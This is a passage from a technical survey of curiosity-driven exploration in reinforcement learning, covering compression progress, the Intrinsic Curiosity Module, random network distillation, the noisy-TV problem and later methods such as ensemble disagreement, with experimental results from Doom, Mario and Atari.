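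On this account, a joke combines familiar ideas in a way that reveals something they share, so the listener can describe them more briefly together than apart. Schmidhuber compares the laugh to the pleasure of learning a skill. When he taught himself to juggle in front of a mirror, he noticed that he grinned whenever he improved, and he later saw the same grin on his daughter when she first stood up.

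### Objections

Schmidhuber's definition of beauty compares only patterns that the observer classes as comparable, such as one face with another. Without this restriction, a blank canvas would seem to count as more beautiful than any portrait, since it takes fewer bits to describe. But the theory does not explain how observers form these classes, so it can't account for why anyone would rather look at a portrait than a blank wall.

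The theory is also difficult to refute, because nobody knows what compressor a person uses. If listeners dislike a piece, a defender can say that its pattern may be too hard for them or too familiar, and if they like it, that they must be making progress. Schmidhuber also excludes pleasures that he attributes to external reward, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives defenders another way to explain away any case that doesn't fit.

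A more practical problem is that the number of bits saved depends on how much data a pattern covers, not on how useful the pattern is. If a robot's camera shows patterned wallpaper, learning the repeating design may save thousands of bits per image. Learning which of two switches opens the door saves one bit each time the robot uses them. A camera with more pixels would widen the gap. Measuring in bits removes the arbitrary choice between meters and centimeters, but the choice of sensors still affects what the agent is rewarded for learning.

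Schmidhuber again assumes that a better world model helps with later tasks, but he acknowledges that a designer can always construct a world in which curiosity makes an agent do worse. Storck's experiments included one such world. It is still unknown how often ordinary environments have this effect, and experiments designed to demonstrate curiosity cannot settle the question.

The later paper *Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, proposed a measure of interestingness that uses fixed compressors instead of learning ones. This avoids repeated retraining, but interest no longer depends on an observer's improvement.

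### What would count as a test

The evidence for the theory of beauty consists mostly of examples. Schmidhuber drew a face and a butterfly using simple geometric rules, and reported that people who understood the rules tended to appreciate the butterfly more. But people who understand a drawing can also see how much skill went into it, and could appreciate it more for that reason. The studies of learning progress in people are more relevant to interestingness, but they measured choices and attention, not the experience of beauty.

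Schmidhuber proposed an experiment in which people try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how rewarding they find it. The reward should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest, and should disappear when the predictions are perfect or stop improving. Brain scans could show whether activity associated with reward follows the same course.

As in the earlier studies, one difficulty is that people may simply enjoy guessing right. A stricter test would use two sets of new melodies that listeners at first predict equally badly, with only one set following a rule they can learn. If compression progress drives their interest, listeners should find both sets equally interesting at first, then come to prefer the set with the rule as they begin to learn it. Once they have mastered the rule, they should still rate those melodies as beautiful but no longer choose to hear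 them. If they kept choosing them, as many people do with favorite songs, and a check showed that they had not forgotten the rule, compression progress would not explain their choice.

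## Prediction error in learned features: the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

By 2017, learning progress and information gain both had a better theoretical case than prediction error as rewards for curiosity. But researchers had mostly tried them on small tables or short lists of sensor readings, while engineers were by then training deep neural networks to play games from screen images. Pathak and colleagues went back to prediction error for their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) because, they wrote, there were "currently no known computationally feasible mechanisms for measuring learning progress". This was too broad, since the 1991 confidence module and Oudeyer's robots had both estimated progress with little computation, but neither had worked with images. ICM keeps prediction error as the reward but changes what the agent has to predict.

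### What is worth predicting

Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups:

1. things the agent can control
2. things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver
3. things that do neither, such as leaves in the wind

The agent should ignore only the third group, but it can't do so if it predicts pixels, because every pixel counts equally in the prediction error. Suppose leaves fill 700 of the 1,764 pixels in a 42-by-42 image, and each is black or white at random. They add 175 to the squared error at every step. A door that opens unexpectedly and turns 20 pixels from black to white adds at most 20.

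Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to learn what matters in each environment, without a designer listing it by hand. They used the agent's own actions as the training signal.

### Inside the module

The module has three parts, all neural networks. The encoder turns an observation s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called features. In the original experiments it received the last four grayscale images, 7,056 numbers in all, and produced 288 features. The inverse model infers the action from two successive states, and the forward model predicts the next state from a state and an action. Both work with features instead of pixels. Each step runs as follows:

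1. The agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′.
2. The encoder computes φ(s) and φ(s′).
3. The inverse model receives both sets of features and predicts which action the agent took.
4. The forward model receives φ(s) and a, and makes a prediction φ̂(s′) of the next features.
5. The controller receives the forward model's error as intrinsic reward:

r_int = (η/2) ‖ φ̂(s′) − φ(s′) ‖²

The constant η sets the size of the reward. The whole agent learns by minimizing one sum:

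−λ E[Σ r] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

E[Σ r] is the controller's expected total reward, including any extrinsic reward. L_I is the inverse model's loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the action the agent took. L_F is half the forward model's squared error. Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.2, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss. As in the 1990 system, the controller learns to increase an error that the forward model learns to reduce.

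The encoder must not be trained to reduce the forward model's prediction error. If it were, it could learn to give every image the same features, which would make prediction trivial and cut the reward to 0. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which uses an inverse model to prevent this kind of collapse in a different system, describes ICM's encoder as learning only from the inverse loss. Identical features would increase that loss because the inverse model could not infer the agent's action from them.

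### Why noise should drop out, and when it doesn't

Suppose a cart moves one square left or right at each step, next to a lamp that flickers at random between 0 and 1. The encoder outputs two features, the cart's position and k times the state of the lamp. The forward model can learn to predict the position exactly, but its average squared error on the lamp feature is at least k²/4. The inverse model needs only the two positions to infer the action, so it does equally well for any k. If training leaves k at 0, the agent gets no reward from the lamp, even though the lamp still flickers.

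But training doesn't push k towards 0 either. An encoder's random initial weights will usually let some of the flicker through, and the inverse loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping useless information. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, call this underfiltering. They expect it to be worst where the agent's actions make little difference, because the inverse loss gives the encoder hardly any guidance there.

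The encoder can also discard too much. A car coming towards the agent may look the same whether the agent has just stepped left or right, so the inverse model doesn't need the car to infer the action. Yet the car can affect the agent, which puts it in the second group, and the features were supposed to include that group. Blad and colleagues give the example of an agent in free fall after a jump it can't undo. What it sees on the way down may matter later, but can't be used to infer its actions during the fall. Training favors information that helps identify the agent's last action, and this overlaps only partly with information about what can affect the agent.

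### Finding a vest in Doom

Pathak and colleagues ran their first tests in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. It could move forward, left or right, or do nothing, and it earned +1 for reaching the vest and 0 otherwise. An attempt ended after 2,100 steps. The researchers made the task harder by starting the agent farther from the vest.

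They compared ICM with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, without curiosity, and with a version that had no inverse model and predicted pixels.

| Start | Shortest route | No curiosity | Pixel prediction | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dense": any of 17 places | Varies | Slow | Slower than ICM | Fastest |
| "Sparse": a distant room | 270 steps | Failed | About as fast as ICM | Learned quickly |
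| "Very sparse": a farther room | 350 steps | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | Perfect score in 66% of runs |

Each method had three runs, so 66% means two of them. The pixel version did well from the "sparse" start, perhaps because it saw the same wall textures at the beginning of every attempt. From the 17 "dense" starts, it had to learn many more textures.

The researchers then replaced 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the "sparse" task. ICM still succeeded most of the time, while the pixel version struggled. This is good evidence that the filter works in the case it was designed for, where the noise is always present and the agent can't affect it.

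On the same task, ICM reached an average score of 100%, compared with 46% for VIME. The comparison is inexact because the VIME figure came from another research group that used a different learning algorithm. The difference in algorithms probably didn't give ICM an advantage, since VIME's algorithm scored 26% without any curiosity and ICM's scored 0%. The researchers also tried random numbers as the intrinsic reward, but no agent found the vest, so a varying reward alone wasn't enough.

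### Mario without a score

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no reward from the game, yet it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, and that part soon becomes predictable.

The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping the pit takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that has never crossed it gets no sign that anything lies beyond. This is the same problem as the combination lock in the first section, because curiosity can reward the agent for a surprise only after the agent has reached it.

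The researchers also moved the trained agent to new levels. The table gives the average distance it covered, with curiosity as the only reward throughout.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, for longer | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

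Level 2 takes place at night, which may explain why the agent at first made almost no progress. Pathak and colleagues argue that practice on Level 1 followed by a little training on Level 2 works better than longer training on Level 2 alone. The average distances of 466 and 456 are too close to support this, given standard errors of 38 and 33. The share of attempts that passed a distance of 600 is better evidence: 43% for the agent with earlier practice and 28% for the other.

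On Level 3, more training made the agent worse. It kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, and by then it could predict everything before that point. Boredom helps a curious agent when it can go somewhere else, but this agent couldn't, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its controller slowly lost the skills it had.

Transfer also worked in VizDoom, except for the pixel version, which failed completely. An ICM agent that had explored one map with only the curiosity reward later learned the "very sparse" task on a different map, with different textures, faster than an ICM agent trained from scratch, and it reached a higher score.

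### Fifty-four environments with no reward

Burda, Pathak and colleagues published *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* in August 2018. They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of the tennis game *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. They used the games' own scores only to judge the results.

They also withheld the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal what the designer wanted. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earned +1 for every step it stayed alive would score well without any curiosity. In the study, death simply returned the agent to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it.

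Burda and colleagues mainly compared four kinds of features. They wanted features to be stable, so that the same image always gives the same features; compact, so that the forward model has little to predict; and sufficient, so that nothing important is missing. None of the four kinds clearly has all three properties.

| Features | Source | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Yes | No | Yes |
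| Random | An encoder whose random weights never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse | ICM's encoder | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Autoencoder | An encoder that learns to keep enough detail to rebuild the image | No | Yes | Yes |

Pixels did badly everywhere. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse features and were somewhat unstable, so the researchers ran only the other two on all the Atari games. Agents with inverse features outscored an agent that acted at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse features beat random ones in 55%. An encoder that had learned nothing was therefore almost as useful as ICM's. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for random features to preserve what matters, and that the forward model learns more easily when its target doesn't shift. (Random network distillation, the subject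 of the next section, also uses a fixed random network, but doesn't predict the next state.)

The learned inverse features transferred better. Agents trained on one *Mario* level learned a similar-looking level faster with either kind of feature, but only the inverse features helped when the new level was set at night.

An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Mario* discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In the robot tasks, one agent learned to strike two balls with a paddle, and a four-legged robot developed something like a walk. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

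Still, beating random play is a weak test, and in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent's rallies kept getting longer after its score had leveled off, which suggests that it was learning to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win. In *Breakout*, curiosity and score go together because each brick the ball removes earns points and also makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Burda and colleagues think many games work like this because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results may reflect game design as much as curiosity, and we should expect curiosity to work less well in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

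### A television in the maze

The same study tested the noisy-TV problem in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned +1 for reaching it. It never reached the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity used either random or inverse features.

The researchers then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

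Random features don't filter anything out, so their failure is unsurprising. The inverse features failed because switching channels was one of the agent's actions. The agent in this maze could also do nothing. When it faced the screen, doing nothing and changing the channel both left the rest of the view the same, so the inverse model could tell them apart only by the picture on the screen.

Suppose the encoder keeps m features of the picture, and each new channel sets each feature to 0 or 1 at random. All m features stay the same after a switch with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the inverse model misses half the switches with one feature but only one in 32 with five. The forward model can't predict any of these features, so its total squared error after a switch averages m/4, which is 0.25 with one feature and 1.25 with five. Keeping more features therefore helps the inverse model detect switches,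 but it also increases the agent's reward from noise.

The threefold division has the same gap. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears next. A channel switch therefore counts as something the agent controls, which the module is meant to predict, but the module can't predict the new picture.

### Later tests

Pathak, ICM's lead author, soon acknowledged the problem. He, Gandhi and Gupta wrote in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) that inverse features can handle noisy observations but "fail when the agent itself is the source of noise". They also tested a prediction-error reward on a real robot arm with objects in front of it. After 700 interactions, only 1% of the arm's actions touched an object, compared with 17% for random actions. Either the reward or the algorithm that learned from it could have caused this result, because the trial didn't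 test them separately.

Hou and colleagues measured how much random readings reduce exploration in a simulation of a car in a valley. They added a control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. An agent with inverse features visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this control, close to the best of seven methods. Adding the control cut its coverage to 13%, the largest drop of the seven.

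More surprisingly, noise that the agent couldn't control also lowered ICM's scores. Savinov and colleagues first reproduced ICM's success in VizDoom, so their implementation was probably sound. They then used mazes whose layout and textures changed with every attempt, and filled a quarter of the agent's view with constantly changing noise. In the easier of two tasks, ICM's score fell from 23.8 to 7.7. The score without curiosity also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6, so the noise must have made the mazes harder to see as well. In the harder task, ICM slightly outscored the agent without curiosity when there was no noise (11.2 to 8.6), but scored lower when there was (6.0 to 8.7). ICM's resistance to white noise in a single fixed map in 2017 may therefore not extend to more varied surroundings.

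Blad and colleagues found that an agent's own actions can cause the noisy-TV problem, even without added noise. Their agent had to pass through a chain of rooms with closed doors and could see only a small area in front of it. Over 50 runs in each setting, ICM clearly helped with three and four rooms, but with six it did hardly better than the same algorithm without curiosity. Whenever the agent turned, it saw things that its previous view hadn't contained, so the forward model couldn't predict them. Turning is also one of the easiest actions to recognize from two successive views, as long as the features record what is visible. The encoder therefore kept the details that the forward model got wrong, and in the six-room version the agent spent most of its steps turning.

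It is also unclear how much the module helps with ordinary game scores. In a small side test, Burda and colleagues added curiosity to the built-in reward of five Atari games where points are rare. The average score rose in four of them, but they ran only three trials of each and saw no large difference overall.

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared ICM with several rival methods more carefully, giving each the same strong learning algorithm and the same 200 million frames of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, all of these methods clearly beat a simple agent that acted at random some of the time. In the other five games they classed as hard to explore, the methods did not visibly differ from the simple agent. In easy games, ICM only matched it. They had tuned every method on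 *Montezuma's Revenge*, which may have held back the results elsewhere. Even so, they concluded that some of the progress earlier papers had credited to curiosity probably came from better learning algorithms.

ICM's learned features may be worth keeping even where its prediction-error reward fails. Blad and colleagues replaced that reward but left ICM's networks and training unchanged, and their agent solved the six-room task.

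## Prediction error on a fixed random target: random network distillation

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module changed which features the agent had to predict, but a random channel switch could still make those features unpredictable. In October 2018, Burda and colleagues gave the agent a deterministic prediction problem. Their method, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent according to how badly one neural network imitates another. RND brought a large advance on a notoriously hard video game, but its reward measures how unfamiliar an observation is rather than how much the agent has yet to learn about its world.

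### A network that nobody trains

RND adds two networks to the agent. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The predictor network receives the same observation and learns by gradient descent to produce the same list. (Distillation is the usual term for training one network to reproduce another's outputs.) Each step runs as follows:

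1. The agent acts, and a new observation x′ arrives.
2. The target computes f(x′), and the predictor computes its imitation, f̂(x′).
3. The controller receives the squared difference as intrinsic reward.
4. The predictor trains on recent observations, which reduces its error on them and on others like them.

r_int = ‖ f̂(x′) − f(x′) ‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning, but it always gives the same outputs for the same view, so the predictor can learn them and the reward for that view fades.

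This design removes two of the four sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues listed. Chance can't affect the answer, because the target is a fixed function of an observation that the predictor also receives. A predictor with the same architecture as the target is also powerful enough for the problem, because some setting of its weights would reproduce the target exactly. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, these choices "make RND immune to the noisy-TV problem".

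If training ever found that perfect setting, the reward would be 0 everywhere, even in places the agent had never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images the same, and then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The zeros stood for places the agent has often visited, and the other digit for places it has rarely seen. The error was high when the training set held few examples of the other digit and fell as their number grew. Ordinary gradient descent didn't copy the target perfectly, though a more powerful training method might.

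### Novelty and ignorance

Schmidhuber's 1990 system, Oudeyer's robots and ICM each had a model that learned to predict the results of actions. RND's predictor receives neither the action nor the previous observation, so it can't learn how the world works. The table compares its error with that of an ordinary world model.

| Situation | World model's error | RND's error |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decides whether a lamp lights | Never falls below 0.25 on average | Falls to 0 once the lamp is familiar both on and off |
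| Ten switches each light a different lamp | Falls to 0 once the model has learned the wiring | Falls to 0 once every lamp is familiar |
| A counter goes up by one every second | Falls to 0 once the model has learned the rule | Can rise again whenever the display looks new |

An RND agent's reward for exploring the switches may fade before it has learned which switch lights which lamp. The agent may also keep earning reward for watching the counter long after it could have predicted every number.

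RND is therefore closer to counting than to the earlier forms of curiosity. In a small maze, an agent can count its visits to each square and earn a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. Counting works poorly with camera images because exactly the same image seldom appears twice. RND avoids this problem because training on one view also lowers the error on similar views.

The argument for RND also differs from the argument for the 1990 system, which relied on the assumption that a better model helps with later tasks. RND's predictor learns an arbitrary function that is no use for any task, so the argument for RND relies instead on the assumption that undiscovered rewards lie in unfamiliar places.

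In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared RND with an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. The networks tend to disagree about inputs unlike any in the data, so the variance of their predictions is a common measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the idealized case of infinitely wide, fully trained networks, they proved that half of RND's average squared error has the same distribution as this variance. An RND pair with 512 outputs can thus stand in for an ensemble of 513 networks.

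In this theory, the expected variance depends on which inputs the networks trained on but not on the answers they learned. That fits the view that RND's error measures where the agent has been. In a small numerical test, the match improved as the networks became wider. But infinitely wide networks, unlike practical ones, don't develop new features during training, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to practical networks.

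### Details that decided success

OpenAI reported that seemingly small details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and one that could pass the first level.

One such detail is the scale of the observations. The target can't adapt to its inputs, so if they vary little, it may give nearly the same output for all of them. The program therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its standard deviation and limits the result to between −5 and 5. Suppose a pixel is 1 in one frame out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so when it lights up, its normalized value is about 10, which the limit reduces to 5. Small, rare changes on the screen can then noticeably change the target's output.

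The size of the errors also varies between games and during training. To keep the reward in a usable range, the program divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total discounted curiosity reward.

Burda and colleagues also argued that the total of future curiosity rewards should continue past "game over". Suppose an agent can stay in familiar rooms, where its future curiosity reward is worth 1, or try a jump that succeeds one time in five and leads to new rooms worth 4. If the total stops at death, the jump is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent stays put. But a failed jump only sends the agent back to the start. If playing on from there is worth 0.9, the jump is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.52, so the agent jumps.

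The total for the game's own score, by contrast, should stop when the agent dies. If it continued past death, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The researchers therefore had the controller learn two estimates of future reward, one for curiosity and one for the score, and add them together.

Separate estimates also allow different discount factors. The best agents used 0.99 for curiosity and 0.999 for the score. This matters in a game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, because a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99. Having two estimates didn't help in itself, since a single estimate did slightly better when both totals stopped at death.

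### Twenty-four rooms

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player searches an underground maze for keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, lasers and pits. The first level has 24 rooms. An agent that acts at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. In 2016, an agent with a bonus based on estimated visit counts explored 15 rooms and averaged about 3,700 points.

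Most of the RND experiments used 128 copies of the game at once and 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Agents that never received the score consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. In four of five runs with the best settings, these agents reached 6,700 points, more than the human average of 4,753. The agents earned points because they had to pick up keys to reach new rooms, and the game rewards picking up keys. They didn't score consistently, because they had no reason to repeat these actions once they were familiar.

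With the score added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In a larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game, the average score was 10,070. In one run of a smaller but longer experiment, the agent visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once, with 17,500 points.

Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm without curiosity, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on six hard games. They also tested a version of RND that differed only in predicting random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action.

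| Game | RND | PPO alone | Next-state prediction | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

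RND beat the human average in three games, though PPO without curiosity also did so in *Gravitar*. RND made no progress in *Pitfall!* and hardly affected the score in *Solaris*. Its clearest gains over PPO were in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state did worse than one with no curiosity reward. The researchers had set the game to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent on the boundary between two rooms therefore couldn't predict which room it would see next, and it kept going back and forth between them. This was the noisy-TV problem in an ordinary game. RND avoided it because both rooms soon became familiar.

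The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so to reach it the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent found the strategy only occasionally, by chance. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

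A reward that is merely many actions away may be easier to reach. *HAC Explore* (McClinton, Levy and Konidaris, 2021) combined a variant of RND with a controller whose upper levels set intermediate goals for the lower ones. The combination solved a simulated robot task that takes more than 1,000 actions and gives a reward only at the goal.

Later methods beat RND's game scores. Go-Explore, which returns to promising places it has already reached and explores from there, scored several times as much as RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) objects that Go-Explore relies on domain knowledge, because it drastically shrinks the images before grouping them. Never Give Up combined RND with a memory of the current attempt. Its successor, Agent57, beat the human benchmark in all 57 standard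 Atari games, including the three in the table where RND fell short.

### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behavior in *Pitfall!*.

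They suggest that the agent does this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and so rare in its experience. An agent in a safe corridor can collect thousands of similar views, while one jumping over a skull gets only a few before it lands or dies. The predictor therefore has less data to train on for the jump, and its error stays higher.

If this is right, the agent is attracted to dangerous situations because their danger makes them rare. Continuing to add up curiosity reward after the agent dies may strengthen the effect, since the agent then loses little of that reward by dying. This is reasonable in a game that restarts, but it would be a poor assumption for a robot that can break.

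### Endless new images

The claim of immunity holds for a coin flip, which produces only two observations, and for a television that switches at random between 20 fixed pictures, because the predictor can learn the target's output for each one. But the predictor can predict the target's output only for images similar to those it has trained on. If the screen keeps showing new images, the agent can keep earning reward.

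A simplified case shows how long this might last. Suppose the screen has 10,000 pixels, each −1 or 1, and both networks are linear, so every output is a weighted sum of the pixels. The predictor learns to match the target perfectly on every frame it has seen. With 20 fixed pictures, the reward disappears after the agent has seen each one once. With white noise, every frame is new, and training on each one reduces the expected error on the next by one ten-thousandth of the initial error. After 1,000 frames, 90% of the reward remains. It reaches 0 at about 10,000 frames, when the predictor's weights match the target's.

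So noise eventually stops attracting this agent, whereas it would keep attracting an agent that predicts the next frame. But practical networks are not linear and have many more weights, so the reward could last far longer. Hou and colleagues therefore argue that noise can mislead rewards for novelty as well as for prediction error, and experiments have found that noise can hurt RND's performance too.

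### Uneven rewards and a repair

Even without noise, RND gives different rewards for equally unfamiliar places. Suppose an agent has never visited two rooms, and their initial errors happen to be 0.9 and 0.3. If each visit halves the error for that room only, the agent goes to the first room twice before it tries the second, because after one visit the first room's error is 0.45, still higher than 0.3.

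Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this "initial bonus inconsistency". They also describe a final inconsistency, in which, after long training, the rewards no longer show which places the agent has visited less often. Lobel and colleagues found related problems when they compared RND's rewards with true visit counts in a 42-by-42 grid. The rewards broadly followed the counts, but with a lot of scatter, and they fell faster than 1/√n for often-visited squares.

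Yang and colleagues gave the predictor several frozen targets and trained it to imitate one chosen at random each time, so it learns their average. Part of the reward is the distance between the predictor's output and that average, and the rest is an estimate of the visit count. In tests on 100 artificial datasets, the rewards were more even than RND's before training and closer to 1/√n afterwards. In their analysis of linear networks, the expected gap between the rewards for two unvisited states is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets. Even infinitely many targets would therefore only halve the gap that remains with one.

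Lobel and colleagues use random targets to count visits. Each time the agent visits a state, the program flips a coin and trains a network to predict the result, 1 or −1, from the state. Because the flips are random, the best the network can do is learn the average of that state's flips. After one visit the average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits the average is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 the other half, so its square averages 1/2. After n visits, the square averages 1/n.

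Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, combined this idea with RND. Their target's output is a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean μ(x) that is fixed for each observation x and a standard deviation σ. The predictor learns the average of the draws, and the reward is its squared distance from the true mean, averaged over the d outputs:

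r_int = ‖ f̂(x) − μ(x) ‖² / d

If the predictor learned the average perfectly, the expected reward after n visits would be σ²/n. With σ = 1, that is 0.25 after four visits and 0.01 after 100. If σ = 0, the method reduces to RND. The added noise doesn't create a noisy-TV problem because the program measures error from the known mean. An agent watching a real coin can't make the same correction because it has no access to the true odds.

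Fang and colleagues reran RND and the 2024 method for comparison. The last column of the table gives RND's scores from 2018.

| Game | Random distribution distillation | Several targets (2024 method) | RND, rerun | RND, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,239 | 6,829 | 5,494 | 8,152 |
| *Private Eye* | 11,223 | 6,057 | 3,318 | 8,666 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,342 | 3,875 | 3,130 | 3,906 |

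The new method beat the rerun of RND in all three games. Against the 2018 scores, however, it was only slightly ahead in *Montezuma's Revenge* and behind in *Gravitar*, though this comparison is rough because training conditions may have differed. The method also beat RND in all eight simulated robot tasks that Fang and colleagues tried, often by a wide margin.

Their theory treats the target's outputs for different states as independent, but they acknowledge that similar states may have similar outputs in practice. Some similarity is useful, because an agent with a camera has to recognize a room from a new angle. A perfect count of exact images would also make white noise more attractive, because every frame would be new and the reward would never fall.

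## Separating noise from learnable structure in deep networks

Random network distillation keeps rewarding an agent for random images as long as they look new. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding only what the world model could learn, and since 2019 researchers have tried several ways of doing this with deep networks. To estimate what is learnable, they have used disagreement between models, the errors of an earlier version of the model, or the movement of a network's weights, rather than the size of the latest error.

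### Disagreement between models

In their 2019 paper on exploration, Pathak and colleagues trained an ensemble of five forward models, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_int = (1/K) Σ ‖ fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a) ‖²

Here K is the number of models, fₖ(s, a) is the prediction of model k, and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction. At lever C, where a coin flip decides whether the lamp lights, five untrained models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.08. After many pulls they all predict about 0.5, so the reward approaches 0, even though each model's squared error stays at 0.25.

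The models take longer to agree about noise than about a lever that always does the same thing. At lever C, each model has trained on a different sample of coin flips, so their averages differ by chance. If each model learns the average of its sample, the variance between their predictions after n pulls is about 0.25/n. For a television screen with 10,000 random pixels, the total variance after n frames is about 2,500/n, which is still 25 after 100 frames. The agent should eventually leave the television, but it may waste a lot of time there first.

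The formula for disagreement doesn't include the next observation, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm's controller directly by gradient descent. With disagreement as the reward, 67% of the arm's actions touched an object. In the same trial, a reward for prediction error did worse than random action.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, point out that an agent rewarded for past errors returns to places that were unfamiliar at first but may no longer be. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses its world model to imagine sequences of actions and seeks out those for which the predictions of five small one-step models disagree. It controlled simulated bodies using camera images and explored without any task before receiving reward functions for standing, walking or running.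 It then learned these tasks inside its world model, without further practice outside it, and did almost as well as an agent that had received the task rewards throughout.

Sekar and colleagues also show that disagreement approximates information gain if the noise level in every model is fixed at the same value everywhere. The method is still used. For example, *InDRiVE* (2025) applies it to a world model for driving, with ICM and RND as baselines.

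### Subtracting the predicted noise

A single network can also estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the forward model two outputs for each of the D sensor readings, a prediction x̂ and a variance σ̂². The reward is

r_int = (1/D) Σ [ (x − x̂)² − η σ̂² ]

where η sets how much of the variance to subtract. For each reading, the network learns by minimizing

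(x − x̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so the network can't avoid the penalty for every error by predicting more noise. With λ = 1, the best σ̂² is the average squared error. At lever C this is 0.25, and subtracting it from the squared error leaves an average reward of 0.

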